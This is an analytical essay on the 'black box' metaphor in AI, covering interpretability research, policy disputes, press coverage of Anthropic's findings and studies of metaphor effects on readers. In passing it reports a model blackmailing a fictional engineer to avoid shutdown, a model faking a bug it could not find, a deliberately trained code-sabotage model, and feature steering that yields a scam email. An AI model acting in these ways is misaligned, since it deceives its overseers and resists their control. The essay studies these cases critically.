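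Disclosure rules and outside audits deal with secrecy, education or expert advisers can make up for people's lack of training, and interpretability research is a remedy for complexity. IBM's *What is black box AI?* similarly distinguishes systems that developers obscure on purpose, often to protect intellectual property, from systems that become black boxes as a by-product of their training.

The different senses of "black box" are easy to confuse. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess mortgage applications and turns down a woman with a good salary. When she asks why, a spokesman tells her that AI is a black box and that even leading researchers cannot explain its decisions. This is largely true of the model's internal computation. But she may want to know which records the bank gave the model, what instructions it added, how often the model rejects people from her neighbourhood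 and whether an employee checked the result. The bank knows these things or could find them out, but the spokesman uses the researchers' ignorance as an excuse for not telling her.

Looking inside a bank's model would not by itself explain a refusal to the applicant. If the bank's engineers traced the refusal to a feature for her postcode, she would learn this only if they told her. If they published the attribution graph, she would see hundreds of nodes but lack the training to judge their labels. The graph also wouldn't show why the bank had decided to give the model postcodes.

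In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) writes of the AI industry in general, "Interpretability is not transparency." He recalls that when campaigners attacked black boxes years ago, they wanted to know about data and decision-making, such as what banks were using to automate loan decisions. He wants companies to publish their training data, the criteria they use to assess it and the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model. His example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk promised would be a "maximum truth-seeking AI". Salvaggio attributes its distinctive character to an instruction in a hidden prompt to give "truthful and based insights". People can understand that instruction without interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders, provided they can see it.

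### What "nobody knows how it works" leaves out

In a 2025 safety test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail a fictional engineer who planned to shut it down. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) said Anthropic "doesn't know why its machine went rogue and malicious".

Salvaggio replied that Anthropic's testers had set up the scenario. They supplied the compromising information and left the model with two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown, and it responded with blackmail 84% of the time.

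Developers know a great deal about their models, starting with the architecture and training procedure they chose. They also know that models improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, a trend Amodei described to a policy audience in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. And they can run a model many times and count how often it does something, which is where the 84% figure comes from.

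But Salvaggio goes too far in the other direction when he treats this general knowledge as an explanation of the blackmail. He writes that the model "responds to text by generating similar text" and that "we know how that part works". This would have been just as true if the model had attempted blackmail 5% of the time, so it cannot explain why the rate was 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generates text in response to text, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a similar test. To explain the difference, researchers would need to know something specific about these two models.

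The If Anyone Builds It site accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think advanced AI could kill everyone and want companies to stop building it. On the site, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* compares understanding an AI with understanding a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how it works wants to know about the gears, so an answer about quantum fields wouldn't help, even though it would be true of every atom in the differential. People who know a model's weights and its training algorithm similarly understand it at the wrong level to explain a surprising answer. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares write, the engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue could have said what every number inside it meant.

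Developers know how they built and trained a model and can measure much of its behaviour, but they often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. This description is more accurate than "nobody knows how it works". It is also more useful to a legislator, because it suggests that governments can ask for tests of behaviour without waiting for better explanations.

### What "opened" leaves out

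Kahn's (2025) Fortune article, *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, reported on circuit tracing. IBM's headline, *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, went a little further. Opening an ordinary box reveals all its contents at once, whereas interpretability researchers have explained particular behaviours one at a time.

One of these behaviours was a mistake that many language models used to make, saying that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Yudkowsky describes a demonstration by the research lab Transluce, which had collected the texts that most strongly activated each part of a small Llama model and trained another AI to summarise them in English. When the model processed the question, some of the strongest activations were in parts associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When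 the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

Yudkowsky praised the demonstration and wrote that it was the first time he had seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought. He also noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. The demonstration explained one error in one small model, but not how the model compares numbers correctly, let alone how it holds a conversation.

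The computing power needed for a complete search is another reason not to treat a few successes as a full understanding of a model. According to *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work* (Perrigo, 2024), a TIME article on the research that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Anthropic's researchers cautioned that identifying every feature with their methods at the time would take more computing power than training the model had.

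Nanda has rejected both extremes. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he called AI models "mysterious black boxes" but also told host Rob Wiblin that neural networks are "only kind of a black box". *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out".

### Andreessen Horowitz and the "resolved" problem

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies developing powerful "dual-use" models to give the government information about their training and safety test results. Four days later Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in technology start-ups, and a group of allies published a letter to Biden objecting to the order.

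Its signatories included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as well as Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. Press Herald also names the chief executives of Shopify, Replit and the French AI company Mistral. In *Open Source AI*, McNamara (2023), who signed the letter, wrote that its main complaint was that the order's broad definitions threatened open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify.

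The letter acknowledged that advocates of safety guidelines often call AI models black boxes, because the logic behind the models' conclusions is not transparent. But it claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured "the integrity of open-source code models".

Andreessen Horowitz later used the same sentence in *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, its submission to an inquiry by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The firm also argued there that "overbearing regulations" could hand leadership in AI to China. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made the same claim about black boxes at a bipartisan forum in the US Senate.

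Nanda responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". In 2024 Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Yudkowsky and Soares report that Casado admitted, when pressed, that the statement wasn't true. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody involved has corrected the record with either government. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stake in the dispute, but they quote Nanda and Carmack directly.

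The argument would fail even if the claim were true. Researchers who fully understood a model might find that it was dangerous, so understanding alone does not ensure its integrity. The argument also confuses two kinds of opacity when it moves from "resolved" to "open-source". Publishing a model's weights ends the secrecy about them, but the company that trained the model had the weights all along and still could not explain its answers. The word "open" makes this easy to miss because it suggests that publishing a model also opens the black box.

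### Where the claim came from

The letter did not specify which advances had resolved the problem. About a month before the letter, Anthropic had announced that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in a small, single-layer model. Six months after the letter, Casper (2024) wrote in *EIS XIII* that the way Anthropic presented such work had real-world consequences, and that this publicity seemed to have contributed to the claim made to policymakers.

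Commenters replied that Anthropic had never said interpretability was solved and that the error was Andreessen Horowitz's. Casper found this "basically fair", but still wanted to know where people in government would get the idea that the problem was solved. He expected that statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" played a part.

Anthropic published that statement in May 2024, too late to have influenced the letter. The October 2023 announcement could have influenced it, but the timing is the only evidence. If the signatories did have that announcement in mind, they generalized from one tiny model to every open-source model in use.

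Casper also asked what researchers owe to readers who may misuse their work. One commenter thought it reasonable to ask researchers to "write defensively", though it might not be worth the effort. Defensive writing would probably not have helped here, because some who signed the letter knew enough about neural networks to recognise the error, and Carmack did so once someone pointed it out.

### Whether it had any effect

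There is little sign that the sentence persuaded anyone. Neither the Press Herald article nor McNamara's summary mentions black boxes. The article covers the signatories' objections to the order, including the cost of reporting requirements and the risk to competition. McNamara does argue that closed models "often lack oversight", but this is a complaint about secrecy. *The Stifling Potential of Biden’s Executive Order on AI* (Le, 2024), a post on a law journal's blog, cites the letter as a warning about innovation and open source. By February 2024 Horowitz was attacking the order on different grounds, telling Axios that parts of it were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" (*AI startups and academics get louder in DC*, 2024), meaning that large companies had shaped the rules to suit themselves.

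The House of Lords committee published its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), that same month. The committee's chair, Tina Stowell, said that open source "must be part of the future" (OpenUK, *Open source must be part of AI future*, 2024). In a later debate she urged the government to avoid policies that limit open-source AI (Computer Weekly, *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*). Andreessen Horowitz would have welcomed this, but Stowell's reasons concerned markets and smaller companies. She also wanted the government to avoid favouring either open or closed models.

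Other evidence to lawmakers contradicted the firm. In *Michael Capps Statement*, a document on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Capps warned that users of black-box models "have no way of scrutinizing the model". In May 2024, a House of Commons committee identified the black box as perhaps the most far-reaching challenge AI poses.

Andreessen Horowitz has since made a more modest argument. In 2026 it joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others in an open letter urging Washington not to crack down on models with downloadable weights, as The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reports. In a passage quoted by Willison, the signatories argue that such models let many researchers "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards". This claim about access can be true even if nobody can explain what the models do.

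### What Amodei asked governments to do

Amodei argued from the opposite premise, that developers do not understand their models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he proposed that governments require AI companies to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He thought companies would learn from one another and compete to look responsible. Anthropic had already suggested a similar rule to California.

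A disclosure rule would address secrecy by requiring a company to tell the public what it does about its limited understanding of its models. It would not make the models easier to understand. The case for the rule does not depend on a comparison with MRI or a black box, and would be just as strong if interpretability made no further progress.

Amodei argued against a law requiring companies to carry out an "AI MRI", at least for now, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". A legislator who heard his own metaphor could reasonably propose such a law, as governments already require vehicle inspections, but an inspector needs to know what counts as a pass.

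Amodei's third proposal was to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. He had long supported this for national security reasons, and he added interpretability as another reason. He argued that if democracies were one or two years ahead, they could use some of that lead to improve interpretability before they built the most powerful systems. Without export controls, he expected China and the United States to reach powerful AI at the same time, and then neither could risk slowing down.

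This argument depends much more on the metaphor, because Amodei wrote that a lead of a year or two could decide whether an "AI MRI" works in time. His own dates leave it uncertain whether that lead would be enough. If developers had powerful AI within reach in 2027, as he thought possible, and waited two years, they would resume in 2029, a year before the earliest date he forecast for a reliable scan. The delay would be enough if interpretability progressed faster than he forecast, or if powerful AI took longer. He also wrote that every advance in interpretability helps, so a delay could be worthwhile even without a finished scan.

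A bigger difficulty is that American companies compete with one another, in addition to the competition between two countries that Amodei expected to make a slowdown impossible. A national lead over China gives none of these companies a reason to let a domestic rival go first. To "spend" the lead by waiting, they would need an agreement or a law, and the essay does not propose one.

### What official documents ask for

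The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which worried about black boxes, took the metaphor further than Amodei did. It wrote in *Governance of AI* that the reasoning behind an AI system's recommendations "may be strictly unknowable". This concerned the committee because public policy, like science, mostly relies on people being able to examine the reasons for a decision. According to Wired-Gov, the committee concluded that there must be stronger testing of a model's outputs if nobody can see its chain of reasoning.

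"Unknowable" is too strong. Researchers found that Claude could use Texas as an intermediate step to get from Dallas to Austin, which someone might have called unknowable a few years earlier. The committee's recommendation to test outputs is sensible even if the reasoning is merely unknown, or if researchers can explain it only some of the time. But a government that believes the reasoning is unknowable may see no point in paying for research into it.

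The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, did not use the black box metaphor. It acknowledged that technologists understand how language models work at a high level but often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes advanced AI harder to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. The plan recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Twenty months earlier, Andreessen Horowitz had told the previous president that the problem was resolved. The firm liked the plan for other reasons. In *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) praised it for putting scientific progress and open source at the centre.

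In August 2026 a group of Democratic senators applied the phrase "black box" to the government itself. The Trump administration had suspended two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the senators worried that customers and allies would stop relying on American models if they might lose access because of "a black-box U.S. Government process". *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, explains that the senators wanted answers about the administration's "opaque standards" for judging whether a model is a national security risk.

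The senators were complaining about secrecy. Officials presumably know how they reached their decision and could publish their criteria. The word "secret" would have made the same point, and nobody could have mistaken it for a comment on the models.

### Mystery as a selling point

In July 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced the J-space, Will Douglas Heaven called it a genuine discovery in The Algorithm, MIT Technology Review's AI newsletter. But he thought Anthropic was leaning into a familiar story, in which the company has built a very mysterious technology and people needn't worry because Anthropic will also be the one to figure it out. He added that the gaps in people's understanding of language models play "into the mythmaking".

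Anthropic has a commercial reason to tell this story. Amodei wrote in his essay that the company would try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries where customers value an explanation for decisions. Salvaggio argues that companies also need mystery, because without awe, customers would think a product that its maker could not control was shoddy. Casper was harsher in 2024, when he wondered whether Anthropic's interpretability research was better explained by "safety washing" than by practical safety work. That accusation is harder to sustain now that the company uses interpretability tools in its audits.

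The reply is that the ignorance is real, and that people with no reason to promote Anthropic also acknowledge it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a summit in 2024, "We certainly have not solved interpretability." Gao and Nanda made the same point while working for Anthropic's competitors, as did Yudkowsky and Soares, who want all these companies to stop developing more powerful AI.

The admission can also lose a company business. Amodei acknowledged that opacity keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical work, and is a legal obstacle in mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that interpretability had no commercial value for about the first four years Anthropic worked on it, and that the company had published all of this work for others to use. In the essay he encouraged competitors to invest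 more in it, which suggests that Anthropic was not trying to keep a monopoly on the solution.

Heaven did not deny that the ignorance is real, so he and the company's defenders can both be right, since a true admission can also be good publicity. The promise that Anthropic will be the one to figure the technology out is weaker. Much of the evidence about Anthropic's methods comes from other groups, such as Nanda's team, and its own interpretability researchers have lowered the priority of explaining a model completely.

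A company can also be open about what nobody understands while withholding what it knows. *When the black box problem becomes the default message* argues that AI companies benefit from blurring the two, because the public then treats questions the companies could answer as unanswerable. Its examples of withheld information include unpublished research, safety test results and internal monitoring logs. It also objects that important details in system cards become public only on the day a model is released, so outsiders can't comment beforehand. Companies could publish all of this earlier without any progress in interpretability.

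## From research paper to headline

Anthropic published its best-known interpretability results twice, in long technical papers and in short posts for the public. Journalists drew on both, interviewed the researchers and added headlines. Writers can drop a qualification or add an exaggeration at any of these steps. Three of the company's announcements, from 2024, 2025 and 2026, received enough coverage to trace individual claims from paper to headline. All three come from one company, so they can't show how AI news works in general.

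### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported the Golden Gate Bridge feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, after training sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. Nearly all the texts that activated the feature most strongly mentioned the bridge, while other landmarks and similar bridges activated it weakly. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When the model processed the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Japanese, Russian or Greek, this feature was the most active on average.

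The researchers fixed the feature at ten times its maximum value to test whether it influenced the model. At this setting, the model described itself as the bridge.

Later that week, Anthropic let the public try an altered model for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes some of the model's answers. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

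The demonstration showed that a feature can steer a model's behaviour. Anthropic had not told the model to pretend to be a bridge or given it extra training, so the change in the feature must have caused the change in the answers. The company called this "a precise, surgical change". The intervention was precise in that it altered one feature, but it brought the bridge into most answers, whether or not the bridge was relevant.

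The demonstration did not prove that Anthropic had mapped the model. The autoencoders covered only the middle layer, and their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance there. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the roughly 34 million features were "dead" (never active in a sample of 10 million tokens), which left about 12 million. Amodei's later figure of over 30 million features therefore appears to include the dead ones. Without them, Anthropic had found only about 1% of the billion or more concepts he thought a model might contain, rather than 3%.

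The research also did not show that steering could make a model safe. When the researchers fixed a feature for scam emails at ten times its maximum, the model wrote a scam email, which it normally refused to do. In a more encouraging test, they asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, which is impossible for this type of network. When they raised a feature for inner conflict to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. But this test used one simple prompt, and Templeton and colleagues called their investigation of such features "extremely nascent". They also warned that a model can have a feature for lying because it knows about lies, even if it never tells one.

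### What the 2024 coverage kept

In its main post about the paper, "Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model", Anthropic promised the "first ever detailed look" inside a modern commercial model. In the last paragraphs, it acknowledged that it had found a small subset of the model's concepts, did not yet know which circuits used them, and still had to show that the features could improve safety.

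Most of these limits reached the press. Perrigo's TIME article, which appeared on the day of the announcement, included two of them near the end. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) quoted the researchers' admission that they had no estimate of how many features there were. VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* was the most sensational of the three, with a reference to "AI mind control", but it kept the most detail:

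| | Feature set to ten times its maximum | Middle layer only | Many features not found | Safety benefit unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, main post | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, demonstration | No | No | No | Yes |
| Perrigo | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Axios | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| VentureBeat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Vivid wording and missing qualifications are therefore separate problems. The announcement of the Golden Gate Claude demonstration kept the fewest qualifications, although it was short and linked to the paper. Readers who knew the research only through the demonstration would not have learned how far Anthropic had turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

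The headlines varied more than the articles. Axios's headline replaced Anthropic's "mind" with "brain" and dropped any sign that the map was partial, but the article's first sentence said that researchers had mapped "portions" of the model. AIwire's headline, *Anthropic Breaks Open the Black Box* (2024), went further than Anthropic, which had written in its post that opening the black box "doesn't necessarily help" because the numbers inside have no clear meaning. The New York Times' headline, *A.I.’s Black Boxes Just Got a Little Less Mysterious*, was more modest than Anthropic's title, and the article's summary said only that researchers "claim to have found clues".

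Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, told Perrigo that the experiments suggested the company was starting to make progress on "an X-ray, or an MRI" of a model. Perrigo himself wrote that researchers had developed a way of "essentially scanning the 'brain'" of a model. Neither the conversation nor the article shows who thought of scanning first. In 2024, Anthropic introduced "mind" and "map", and journalists introduced "breaks open" and "mind control".

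Anthropic made a bolder claim to potential customers in *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for businesses that uses the same research and the same bridge example. The sheet mostly hedges, but it tells companies in regulated industries that interpretability techniques "promise an audit trail" for how a model produced a specific output. The 2024 research could not provide one, because it identified features but did not show how they led to the output.

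### Planning, "lying" and perfect HD

In its March 2025 post about circuit tracing, Anthropic reported that Claude plans its rhymes. The researchers gave the model a line ending in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" became active before it started the next line. When they suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "habit". This is good evidence of planning in that poem. However, in the accompanying paper, Lindsey and colleagues reported finding planning features in only about half the poems they investigated. Anthropic left this out of the post and wrote that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead".

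The company also varied its wording within the post. It put quotation marks around the verb when it wrote that the model "began 'thinking'" of rhymes, but not in the list of main findings, where the model "thinks of possible rhyming words in advance".

Neither of two prominent news articles included the missing half. Perrigo, in *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, described researchers "observing" the model as it planned ahead. Kahn was a little more careful in Fortune, writing that Claude learns to plan "at least when it comes to certain kinds of tasks". But he also thought the results settled questions about "probably most other LLMs", although the researchers had studied Claude 3.5 Haiku.

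A claim about the model's reasoning changed more before it reached readers. When Claude worked backwards from a hint about a cosine and presented the result as a calculation, Anthropic called this "motivated reasoning". For a similar case without a hint, Anthropic used the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshitting", which means saying something without caring whether it is true. Kahn told readers that Claude was "capable of lying about its chain of thought". Lying normally requires an intention to deceive, and the researchers had traced where a number came from but not why the model gave a false account of it. Kahn chose the word "lying", but Anthropic had made that reading easier by writing that its tools could catch the model "in the act" of making up "fake reasoning".

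Some writers also exaggerated how well the researchers could see inside the model. According to Perrigo, they could look back and see "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits were active. This is fair for neurons, whose activations researchers can record exactly, but the features and circuits came from an approximate copy of the model. IBM wrote on its news page that researchers were "watching these processes unfold in real time", but the analysis took people hours, even for short prompts.

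Perrigo and Kahn both reported the limits, but near the end of their articles, so readers who stopped early would have missed them. Perrigo quoted Anthropic's statement that the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and added that the company had "zero visibility" into much of the rest. Kahn explained that the tool was an approximation and could not follow changes in the model's attention.

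It is unclear who first called the research a "breakthrough". Anthropic's post used the milder "progress". Kahn attributed "breakthrough" to the researchers, who may have said it to him. He also quoted Joshua Batson's forecast, which does not appear in the post, that "in another year or two" people would know more about how models think than about how people think. The forecast would be difficult to check because there is no common scale for the two kinds of knowledge.

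Chris Olah complained to Perrigo that people lack "productive language" for discussing these systems. Some believe models understand things just as people do, and others dismiss them as fancy autocomplete. Olah hoped interpretability would let both sides talk about mechanisms. The 2025 articles described mechanisms, but they relied on the language of thinking, lying and scanning to explain why the mechanisms mattered. "Thoughts" and "microscope" were Anthropic's words, while "lying", "perfect HD" and "real time" were added later.

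### "Thinking, but not telling us"

Anthropic announced the J-space in July 2026 with a paper, a post, a video and messages on X. In the post, the company wrote that the J-lens shows what Claude is "thinking but not saying". Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* quotes the video: "We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us." "Not telling us" suggests more strongly than "not saying" that Claude is keeping something from Anthropic.

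One of the video's examples does not fit that description. The researchers told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied an unrelated sentence, and "bridge" and "California" appeared in the J-space. In the video, Anthropic said the J-space "told a different story" from the copying. But Claude was following both instructions, and the researchers already knew the "different story" because they had asked for it.

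Another example, which Heaven reported in MIT Technology Review, involved real cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a large body of code, so it decided to create one. The words "panic" and "fake" appeared in its J-space. But the model also wrote in its chain of thought that it would "pretend" to have found the bug, so anyone reading that text would have caught the cheating without the J-lens.

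The phrase better describes a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code. Anthropic reported that "secretly" and "fraud" appeared at the start of the model's responses to ordinary coding requests, even where the output looked unremarkable.

Anthropic was careful about consciousness, but it also drew attention to the subject. Its post opens with the difference between conscious and unconscious activity in the reader's brain, then says that none of the findings show whether Claude is conscious in the way people are, or feels anything at all. At the end of the post, Anthropic doubts that any experiment could settle the question.

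Axios counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the research paper. The count reflects how prominent the subject was, but not what the researchers claimed about it. A sentence denying that Claude is conscious adds to the total, and researchers could hardly test a theory of consciousness without using the word. Axios noted that Anthropic stopped short of calling its models conscious, and said near the top of the article that the company "hasn't shown that Claude feels or experiences anything".

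The Tom's Hardware headline *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* closely follows Anthropic's own statement that with the J-lens "we can read some of these hidden thoughts directly", although it omits "some" and puts "thoughts" in quotation marks. In the article, Jon Martindale accused Anthropic of "layering marketing language" over an intriguing result. He also reported that the researchers were not comfortable claiming that monitoring the J-space would be enough to detect misalignment.

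Even the sceptical Tom's Hardware article repeated one of Anthropic's overstatements. In a passage on the limitations that Anthropic acknowledged, it quoted the company's post as saying that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without the J-space.

Public descriptions of the blackmail result also left out the numbers. Claude attempted blackmail in 7% of runs without the patterns for "fake" and similar words, and in none with them. Anthropic wrote in its post that the model now threatened blackmail "some of the time", and Tom's Hardware wrote that it was "much more likely" to do so. Both statements are true, but readers could not tell from them that the model still avoided blackmail in 93% of the runs without those patterns.

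Heaven was more guarded. He explained what the hidden words might reveal "if Claude were a person (which it is not)", and repeated the reminder later in the article. He described the words that appeared during the cheating as "a (very) sophisticated form of word association", but admitted that it was hard not to find them unnerving. He also compared the J-lens to a flashlight rather than an overhead lamp, which still suggests someone looking inside the model but makes clear that most of it remains unseen.

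In 2026 the strongest wording about thoughts came from Anthropic, and all three publications qualified it. But the journalists' headlines also described Claude in human terms. MIT Technology Review wrote that Claude "puzzles over concepts," and Axios wrote that it has its own space "to ponder."

### Exaggeration in health news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the original journal articles and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond the journal article. For example, an article might report that people who drink more wine are more likely to have a disease, while the press release says that wine causes the disease.

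| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | News stories after an exaggerated release | News stories after a release without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or laboratory results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The researchers summarised the link with odds ratios. For claims about causes, 81% corresponds to odds of about 4.3 (0.81 ÷ 0.19) and 18% to odds of about 0.22 (0.18 ÷ 0.82), which gives an odds ratio of roughly 20. Judging by the same figures, about 70% of the stories that exaggerated a cause followed a press release that had already done so, and journalists introduced the exaggeration in the rest.

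Exaggeration did not clearly increase coverage. News outlets covered 57% of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Caveats did not seem to reduce coverage either.

This study could not prove that press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because some topics might tempt press officers and journalists equally to exaggerate. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, addressed this with a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine press offices. They left some unchanged. In others they matched the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence, added an explicit statement about whether the study could establish a cause, or did both. They wanted to bring claims in the news closer to the evidence without making journalists less interested.

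Press offices may respond to criticism. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* compared releases from before and after a widely publicised 2014 paper on health news. The share that overstated causation fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, although this could have been a natural fluctuation. Exaggeration in the news also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

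Anthropic's posts serve a similar purpose to these press releases, so the health research is a reason to examine a company's wording before blaming journalists. But the percentages do not apply to AI coverage. Health researchers counted specific errors, such as treating a correlation as a cause, and three announcements cannot show how often AI journalists add their own errors.

### Human-like language in papers and headlines

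For AI, researchers have measured a different feature of news language. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, tested how strongly a sentence presents a technology as human. Their software hides the name of the technology and asks a language model which pronoun would fit the gap:

score = log(probability of a human pronoun ÷ probability of a non-human pronoun)

Suppose the sentence is "The chatbot apologised to the customer", and the software hides "the chatbot". If the language model gives "he" or "she" a combined probability of 60% and "it" 20%, the ratio is 3, and the score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.1. For "The chatbot runs on 500 servers", the probabilities might be 1% and 50%, which gives a score of about −3.9. A score above zero means a human pronoun fits better.

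Cheng and colleagues applied this measure to 15 years of research papers and to news articles about them. Human-like language in the papers increased steadily, and papers about language models had the most. News headlines scored higher than the papers they cited. This suggests that human-like language gets stronger between paper and headline, as happened in 2024 when "mind" became "brain". But the comparison leaves out the company's post or press release, which may come between the two, so it cannot show who strengthened the language. Headlines are also short and often describe someone doing something, which may raise their scores.

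Researchers often use this language before journalists are involved. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) applied the measure to the abstracts of papers that mention language models. Just over 40% of the abstracts contained human-like language in January 2023, and 48% did by December 2024. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) adapted the method to public discussion of language models and their uses in health, with a longer list of terms for the models. Researchers could use a similar approach to compare the paper, post, video and news coverage for each interpretability announcement.

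AnthroScore would miss much of the overstatement in interpretability metaphors. It would not register how much "Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box" overstates, because the sentence attributes nothing human to a model. "Claude declined to answer," by contrast, could get a high score and be accurate. To measure overstatement, researchers would have to check each claim against the original paper, as Sumner and colleagues did by hand. They needed three to four hours for each press release and its related articles.

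## Experiments on whether wording changes readers' judgments

Strong wording misleads readers only if it changes what they conclude. To test whether it does, researchers give several groups of people the same information, worded differently for each group, and compare their answers. Psychologists have tested the effects of brain images and irrelevant neuroscience, and other researchers have tested metaphors for crime and human-like descriptions of AI.

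### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The researchers then asked what Addison should do.

They had already checked what each metaphor might imply by asking 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, while those who imagined a virus all wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading. If readers applied these ideas to crime, those who read the beast metaphor would favour police and prisons, and those who read the virus metaphor would favour reforms such as better schools.

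The students' answers matched this prediction. Of those who read the beast version, 74% mainly proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read the virus version. In a second experiment, where the two reports differed by only one word, the figures were 71% and 54%. When the researchers asked participants what had influenced them most, only 3% in the first experiment and 7% in the second named the metaphor.

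People who gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report containing neither word did not differ in their proposals, so the word alone was not enough to produce the effect. The metaphor's position also mattered in another experiment, in which people chose which part of the problem to investigate further. When the metaphor was in the first sentence, 40% of those who read "beast" chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of those who read "virus". When a later group read the metaphor in the last sentence, their choices did not differ by metaphor.

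Thibodeau and Boroditsky took their results as a sign that a metaphor shapes how people interpret the facts that follow it. If so, a microscope metaphor in a headline should influence readers more than one in the last paragraph. News articles about interpretability often put the metaphor at the top and the limits of the research near the end.

In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) found that metaphors influenced which solutions people chose even when they could see the alternatives in a list.

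### A failed replication and a smaller effect

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) pointed out that the earlier studies had no version without a metaphor and did not measure what people thought before reading. The one-word version of the report also contained phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could support either metaphor. They therefore added a version that called crime a "problem" and versions without the supporting phrases. In two of their four experiments, they also asked for people's views beforehand.

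None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor. The largest had 1,026 participants, enough to detect a small effect. The researchers counted how many of each person's two favourite measures against crime involved enforcement. The average was 1.05 for people who read that crime was a beast, 1.09 for those who read that it was a virus and 1.10 for those who read that it was a problem.

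In the American experiment that measured opinions beforehand, reading the report raised the average from 0.75 to 1.15. The increase was similar whichever version people read.

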